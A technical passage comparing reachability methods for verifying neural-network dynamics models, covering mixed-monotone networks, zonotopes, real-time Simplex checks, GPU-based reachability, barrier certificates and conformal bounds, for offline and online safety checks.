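Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build the decomposition function into the network. Their network is the difference of two subnetworks,

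Φ(x) = Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x).

Both subnetworks have only nonnegative weights and increasing activation functions, so raising an input cannot lower their outputs. For all inputs between lo and hi, the full network's output therefore lies between Φ₊(lo) − Φ₋(hi) and Φ₊(hi) − Φ₋(lo). Computing these bounds takes two forward passes, one at lo and one at hi.

A function can have both tight and loose decompositions. The paper's example is f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

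| Φ₊(x) | Φ₋(x) | Computed range of f |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | −2 to 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | −1 to 1 |

Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no such decomposition can give a range narrower than the function's total variation, which is the largest sum of absolute changes along any path on which no input decreases. Here the total variation is 1 + 1 = 2, so the second decomposition is the best possible. Its range is still twice as wide as the true range, which runs from 0 to 1.

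One method adds the width of the computed box, multiplied by a weight β, to the usual prediction error during training. On a test function with one input, β = 0.05 reduced the ratio of the computed width to the width of sampled outputs from 1.82 to 1.004. The total variation, which is the proven lower bound on the box's width, is at least as large as the sampled range, so the box is within 0.5% of that bound. Prediction accuracy did not fall at this weight, but β = 1 lowered R², the share of variance that the network explains, from 0.985 to 0.939.

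The advantage over zonotopes depends on the number of layers. Without the width penalty, two-layer mixed-monotone networks had a ratio of 5.92, compared with 1.08 for zonotopes on ordinary networks. With eight layers, the ratios were 1.19 and 1.38, respectively.

The results on dimension should be read with more caution. For a function with 100 inputs, Fingerhut and colleagues report ratios of 1.167 for their method and 360 for zonotopes. But at least one of the ordinary networks in that comparison had an R² below 0.9, and they say elsewhere that they do not use such cases to compare methods. The largest comparison without this problem has 20 inputs, with ratios of 1.073 for their method and 1.77 for zonotopes. Also, only two of the inputs enter the function nonlinearly.

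In another experiment, networks were trained to predict the fill levels of two connected water tanks four seconds ahead, then applied repeatedly for up to 40 steps. The mixed-monotone boxes stayed close to the sampled states. For comparison, zonotopes of order 20 were propagated through ordinary networks, in 60 runs for each depth. With three layers, all zonotopes stayed finite but were up to 6.9 times too wide. With eight layers, the median zonotope size exceeded one million after 11 steps, although the sampled set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000 over the test. Nineteen of these 60 runs stayed below a size of 10, so the divergence depended on the trained network and the initial set.

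Order reduction was not the main reason the zonotopes became too large. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made them about ten times smaller after 20 steps but did not change the median step at which they became 100 times too large.

The test favours intervals because the tank system is monotone when the inflow is constant. It also changes the network and the verification method at the same time. On the mixed-monotone networks, ordinary interval propagation gives exactly the same boxes as the two forward passes, but takes longer. The precision therefore comes from the network's design and training.

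These networks predict the next state in discrete time, and Fingerhut and colleagues do not test them as the right-hand side of a neural ODE. If they were used that way, the two subnetworks would provide a decomposition function without needing Jacobian bounds or an initial tube. However, the simple formula would turn x' = −x into lo' = −hi and hi' = −lo, so the box would grow although the true set shrinks. To avoid this, the tool would have to treat each variable's effect on its own rate of change separately, as TIRA does. Even then, the box for a rotating system such as the linear spiral would keep growing.

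## Which methods suit checks during operation, and which suit checks before deployment?

Boxes suit checks during operation when the set of initial states is small, the look-ahead is short and most of the heavy computation can be done in advance. Before deployment, zonotopes and Taylor models usually work better for nonlinear systems with many state variables, because splitting does little to improve a fast but loose method on such systems. Online tests so far have mostly used equations from physics or discrete-time networks, so they provide little evidence of how fast a sound check of a nonlinear neural ODE would be.

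### Two tasks with different costs of failure

| | Before deployment (offline) | During operation (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | hours or days | one control period, often 10 to 100 ms |
| Initial set | all states in which the system may start | the measured state plus sensor error |
| Horizon | the whole manoeuvre | the time needed to stop or recover |
| Hardware | desktop or server | embedded computer that also runs other tasks |
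| Undecided result | more computing, or no proof | switch to a fallback controller |
| Late result | a delay | useless |

If an offline check is undecided, engineers can split the initial set, try a tighter method or run the computation for longer. An online check has to finish before the next command is due and has to treat "undecided" as "unsafe", so a loose reachable set triggers the fallback controller even when there is no danger.

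A small initial set and a short horizon both limit how much precision a box loses. If sensors measure each variable of the earlier linear spiral to within 0.01, the initial box is 0.02 wide.

| Look-ahead | Width of the smallest box | Width under mixed monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 5.98 |

At time 1 the excess is 0.11, which is harmless if the nearest unsafe state is 0.5 away, but at time 3 the box is useless for almost any check.

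### Is a call of 0.3 seconds fast enough?

The measured times do not yet support Sayed's claim, in the summary of his doctoral project, that the interval method is particularly suitable for real-time verification. On a 16-core desktop computer, a TNODEV call takes about 0.3 seconds for two or five state variables. Even that would be too slow for the cruise controller, which acts every 0.1 seconds.

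The cruise-control runs took much longer. With the tanh plant, TNODEV's fastest proof took 20 minutes for 41 calls, an average of about 29 seconds per call. Each call covers 50 control periods, so TNODEV computed for roughly 0.6 seconds for every 0.1 seconds of driving. At that rate, looking one second ahead would take about six seconds. A single call may take longer than the average suggests, because TNODEV can run several at once.

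The method needs little enough arithmetic for checks during operation. For the nonlinear spiral, evaluating the embedding takes about 80 multiplications, and a solver that evaluated it a thousand times would finish in well under a millisecond on a desktop. Most of the 0.3 seconds probably goes to the MATLAB software and possibly to CORA's initial tube. A compiled program with stored Jacobian bounds could be far faster. Sayed lists real-time verification on an underwater vehicle's embedded hardware as future work.

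### Boxes with a fallback controller

Other groups have already run box-based reachability within a control period in the Simplex architecture, where an unverified controller drives the system and a simpler safety controller takes over when a check fails. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) combined an offline analysis with a reachability computation during operation and proved that the combination keeps the system safe. On an inverted pendulum with limited control force, the region of states in which the system could operate was 227% larger than with an earlier approach.

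In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) adapted the algorithm to a one-tenth-scale racing car. They describe the car with four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. The controller issues a command every 50 ms, and the check may use 25 ms of that on a Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer. The check covers the next second, a period they chose based on how long the car takes to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s.

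The check works as follows:

1. It takes the current state, with bounds for uncertainty, and assumes that the controller's latest command stays the same for the whole second.
2. It divides the second into ten steps and computes a box for each. To do so, it bounds how fast states near each face can move outwards and shifts the face accordingly.
3. It tests whether any box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or a box that another car could reach. It assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction.
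4. It estimates that a second pass with half the step size would take twice as long. If enough time remains, it runs that pass, and so on.

If the first pass takes 1 ms, for example, the next three take 2, 4 and 8 ms. The fifth would take 16 ms, but only 10 ms of the budget remain, so the check stops with 80 boxes. Every completed pass returns a sound set. Smaller steps tighten the set but cannot remove the wrapping effect.

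In this design, each false alarm keeps the car under the fallback for at least 1.5 seconds, because the main controller has to issue safe commands for 30 periods in a row before it regains control. Loose boxes are only one cause of false alarms. In tests without the fallback, a controller that steers towards the largest gap had the fewest collisions of the three that Musau and colleagues compared, but the check labelled relatively few of its commands safe. They explain that it often steers close to walls and other cars. The check also assumes a constant command, which probably adds alarms that a tighter set would not prevent, since a steering angle that is fine for 50 ms can lead into a wall if the car holds it for a second.

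The experiment also does not prove that the car is safe. Musau and colleagues did not verify the fallback controller, and they ran the check on ordinary Linux, where it could occasionally miss a deadline. The check also never analyses a neural network. One controller was a network that steers from camera images, but the check uses only its output. This shortcut does not work for a neural ODE, because the network is part of its equations of motion.

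A system that must never miss a deadline needs a bound on its longest possible running time, not just an average. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, obtain such a bound by fixing the precision of the computation in advance. Their smallest bound is 32.861 ms on an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor, which would fit into a 50 ms period but not into the 25 ms that Musau and colleagues allow.

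### Parallel reachability on a graphics processor

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use tighter sets than boxes and a much faster processor. Their tool, DiffReach, writes the reachable set as

c + Az ⊕ I,

where c is a centre, z contains the n initial deviations and the time, A is a matrix and I is a box for the remaining error. This is a Taylor model of degree 1. An optional extra term captures some of the curvature. For neural networks, DiffReach computes the linear part with CROWN, the bounding algorithm introduced earlier, and so keeps the dependence between variables from one step to the next.

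The matrix always has n(n + 1) entries, or 156 for n = 12 and 5,256 for n = 72. This fixed size suits a graphics processor (GPU), which can propagate many such sets at once. The table gives times on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU. The last column compares the computed widths with those of 100,000 simulated states. The simulated states may miss the extremes, so the computed widths may exceed the true ones by less than the column shows.

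| System | State variables | Look-ahead | Time | Computed width relative to simulated width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with ten joints | 40 | 1 s | 0.053 s | 1.75 and 1.96 for the two hand coordinates |
| Same arm, initial set in 512 parts | 40 | 1 s | 0.385 s | 1.53 and 1.44 |
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 2 s | 0.198 s | 1.37 on average for positions |

A single quadrotor with 12 state variables took 0.140 seconds, so six times as many variables increased the time by only 41%. The increase was small because the GPU had spare capacity, and the time would rise faster once the matrices used all of it. For the same reason, splitting the arm's initial set into 512 parts took only seven times as long as analyzing it whole. But 512 (2⁹) parts are only enough to halve the ranges of nine of the 40 variables once.

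Shen and Chou also compared DiffReach with immrax, a GPU toolbox for interval analysis and mixed monotonicity, on 128 random initial sets for a quadrotor. Immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser, and in up to 95% of cases they grew until the numbers overflowed. Splitting each initial set into 64 parts did not fix this. The comparison comes from DiffReach's developers, but it is direct evidence that intervals can fail on a 12-variable system even when they are fast enough. DiffReach has a similar problem over longer horizons. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon to up to five times its length for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the runs ended in infinitely large sets. Splitting along the three angles reduced this to 24%.

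In a hardware test that Shen and Chou describe as qualitative, a Kuka robot arm pushed a T-shaped object to a goal while the planner computed reachable sets for candidate actions. The planner ran about ten times per second, or five with an additional refinement step.

The planner is limited evidence about online verification for two reasons. First, it only penalizes candidate actions with unsafe or large reachable sets, so it could still choose an unsafe action if all the alternatives scored worse. A safety check would have to reject such actions and switch to a fallback. Second, the planner's network predicts the next state in discrete time, so there is no differential equation to solve. DiffReach also accepts neural ODEs, but the table doesn't include any.

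### Moving the work offline

Much of the computation depends only on the model, so a tool can do it before deployment. A linear neural ODE has the exact solution x(t) = Mx(0) + c, and Sayed and colleagues note that TNODEV needs to compute the matrix exponential only once per network. During operation, the tool has almost nothing left to do except multiply each new initial box by stored matrices.

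A half-space check takes even less work. To find the largest value of a·x at time t, the tool stores the row r = aᵀM and the number a·c. If the initial box has centre m and half-widths h, the result is

a·c + r·m + |r|·h,

which takes 2n multiplications, or 24 for n = 12. In the linear spiral, the row for x at time 1 is (−0.377, 0.823). For the initial box with centre (1, 0) and half-widths 0.1, the largest value of x is −0.377 + 0.038 + 0.082 = −0.257. This is exact, whereas mixed monotonicity returned 0.29 in the earlier example. There is therefore no reason to use mixed monotonicity online for a linear model. To cover all times up to t, the tool needs a stored row for each of several time points and a margin for the motion in between.

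For a nonlinear neural ODE, the tool can bound the Jacobian offline over the whole operating region, since no single matrix works for all initial states. During operation, it then needs neither CORA nor an initial tube. Bounds over this larger region are wider and can widen the box considerably, so it may help to divide the region into a few parts and store separate bounds for each. The online tool must also check that the box stays inside the region whose bounds it used.

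Another option is to replace the neural ODE with a network that is easier to check. Sayed and colleagues derived a bound on the difference between a neural ODE and a residual network (ResNet) that takes a single step of a simple numerical solver. They report that this bound is about 16 million times smaller than an earlier one. If the ResNet is safe by a margin larger than the bound, the neural ODE is safe too. A tool could compute the bound offline and check only the ResNet during operation.

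A tool can also divide the state space into cells, prove offline which cells are safe to start from, and store the results in a table to look up during operation. With 20 cells per variable and one bit per entry, a table for four variables has 160,000 entries and takes up 20 kilobytes. A table for 12 variables would take up 512 terabytes.

An invariant set, which no trajectory can leave, avoids the table. One way to describe such a set is a barrier certificate, a function B that satisfies three conditions:

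- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
- B decreases along every trajectory that passes through a state where B = 0.

A trajectory that starts where B ≤ 0 can then never reach an unsafe state. For the linear spiral, B(x, y) = x² + y² − 4 works if all initial states are within 2 of the origin and all unsafe states are more than 2 from it. Along a trajectory, B changes at a rate of −0.2(x² + y²), which is −0.8 wherever B = 0. Checking a measured state takes two multiplications, and the result holds for all future time.

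For more complicated systems, Kranzlmüller and colleagues train a neural network to serve as B. Their training loss uses zonotopes to bound how far the network is from meeting the three conditions, so a loss of zero proves that it meets them. Training and proof both happen offline, so during operation the tool only has to bound the network's output over the small box of possible current states.

An invariant set for the fallback controller also shortens the online horizon. Instead of showing that the main controller is safe for a full second, the tool only has to show that the system stays safe until the next opportunity to switch and is still inside the invariant set at that point. Boxes can be tight over short horizons. For the linear spiral, the box from mixed monotonicity after 0.05 time units is only about 1% wider than the smallest box.

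### What a confidence level replaces

Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability and GoTube, the two probabilistic methods, simulate trajectories from randomly sampled initial states. They then use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate, to estimate how far the trajectories between the samples can go. The result is a ball meant to enclose all the trajectories. At a confidence level of 99%, the remaining 1% accounts for the possibility that the random samples missed the extreme trajectories.

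Sayed and colleagues consider statistical guarantees more appropriate for monitoring during operation than for safety-critical systems. But a statistical guarantee does not make a method fast. GoTube, which offers one, was the slowest tool that finished in the 2022 cartpole comparison. The speed has to come from a simpler calculation. Musau and colleagues cite work by Allen and colleagues that approximates reachable sets with support vector machines and linear regression, which sped up the process by four orders of magnitude. This method also gives only statistical guarantees.

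Conformal prediction bases its guarantee on recorded runs of the real system. For each of m runs, it measures the largest distance between the predicted and actual trajectories. It then sorts these distances in ascending order and takes the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed miss rate. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it stays within this distance of its prediction with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 runs and α = 0.01, this distance is the largest one recorded.

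A sound reachable set contains every trajectory of the model, but the real system may behave differently. A conformal bound accounts for errors in the model, but some trajectories may fall outside it, and it no longer applies when conditions change, for example from a dry road in testing to a wet one. Shen and Chou suggest adding a conformal bound on the model's error to the reachable set, which makes the combined guarantee statistical.

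The more checks a system makes, the higher the confidence each check needs. A controller with a 50 ms period makes 72,000 checks per hour. At 99% confidence per check, there could be up to 720 misses per hour on average. To keep the chance of any miss in an hour below 1% without assuming anything about how misses cluster, each check needs a miss rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Conformal prediction would need about 7.2 million recorded runs to support that rate.

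A confidence level is therefore acceptable when a miss has limited consequences, for example when the check only ranks possible routes or warns an operator, or when a separate sound check prevents collisions. It is a poor substitute for a sound guarantee if one miss can cause a serious accident.

### A choice for two systems

Consider first a controller with a 50 ms deadline, for a machine that a nonlinear neural ODE with four state variables and ten hidden neurons describes. Intervals are a good choice here:

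1. Offline, the engineers bound the Jacobian over the operating region and find an invariant set for the fallback controller.
2. Online, the tool starts from the measured state plus sensor error. The new command takes effect only at the next period, so the tool looks 100 ms ahead: 50 ms under the old command and 50 ms under the new one.
3. It simulates the embedding system, which has eight variables, and adds a margin for solver error.
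4. It accepts the new command if the box avoids all unsafe states on the way and ends inside the invariant set. If the check fails or is still running after 25 ms, the fallback takes over.

Each evaluation of the embedding takes about 320 multiplications. Ten solver steps with four evaluations each take 12,800, which an embedded computer like the Jetson could finish in about a millisecond. The remaining time can be used for splitting. If the engineers cannot find an invariant set, the analysis has to cover the whole period until the machine stops, and the box may become too wide. Zonotopes would be an alternative at this dimension, since a nonlinear system with four variables has only 64 second derivatives to bound, but the developers would need an implementation with a guaranteed running time instead of a general-purpose tool.

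Suppose we have eight hours overnight on a 16-core computer to check a nonlinear model with 12 state variables. Simulations should come first, followed by a Taylor-model or zonotope run on the whole initial set. The cartpole runs took 35.5 seconds in JuliaReach and 14 minutes in NNVODE, so there is time to try several settings.

If the result is undecided, the engineers have to split the set and could analyse the pieces with either a tight method or a fast one. At 35.5 seconds per run on each core, the Taylor-model tool could analyse about 13,000 boxes overnight. TNODEV needed 0.08 seconds per call for the cartpole, so it could analyse about 360,000.

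This advantage is small in 12 dimensions. If all variables are split equally, using 28 times as many boxes makes each box narrower by a factor of only 28^(1/12), or 1.3, compared with 5.3 in two dimensions. The Taylor-model tool is therefore the better choice if it can prove safety for boxes more than 1.3 times as wide as those the interval tool can handle. This threshold is rough because the run times come from different computers and test settings. It also assumes that all 12 variables need splitting. A fast method has a greater advantage when only a few variables matter, as in TNODEV's cartpole proof with 32 boxes.

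Both methods are sound, so the engineers can run them side by side and accept a proof from either one for each box. If some boxes are still undecided in the morning, they can restrict the machine to starting states in the proven boxes. With 32 proven boxes, checking whether a measured starting state is in one of them takes at most 768 comparisons.
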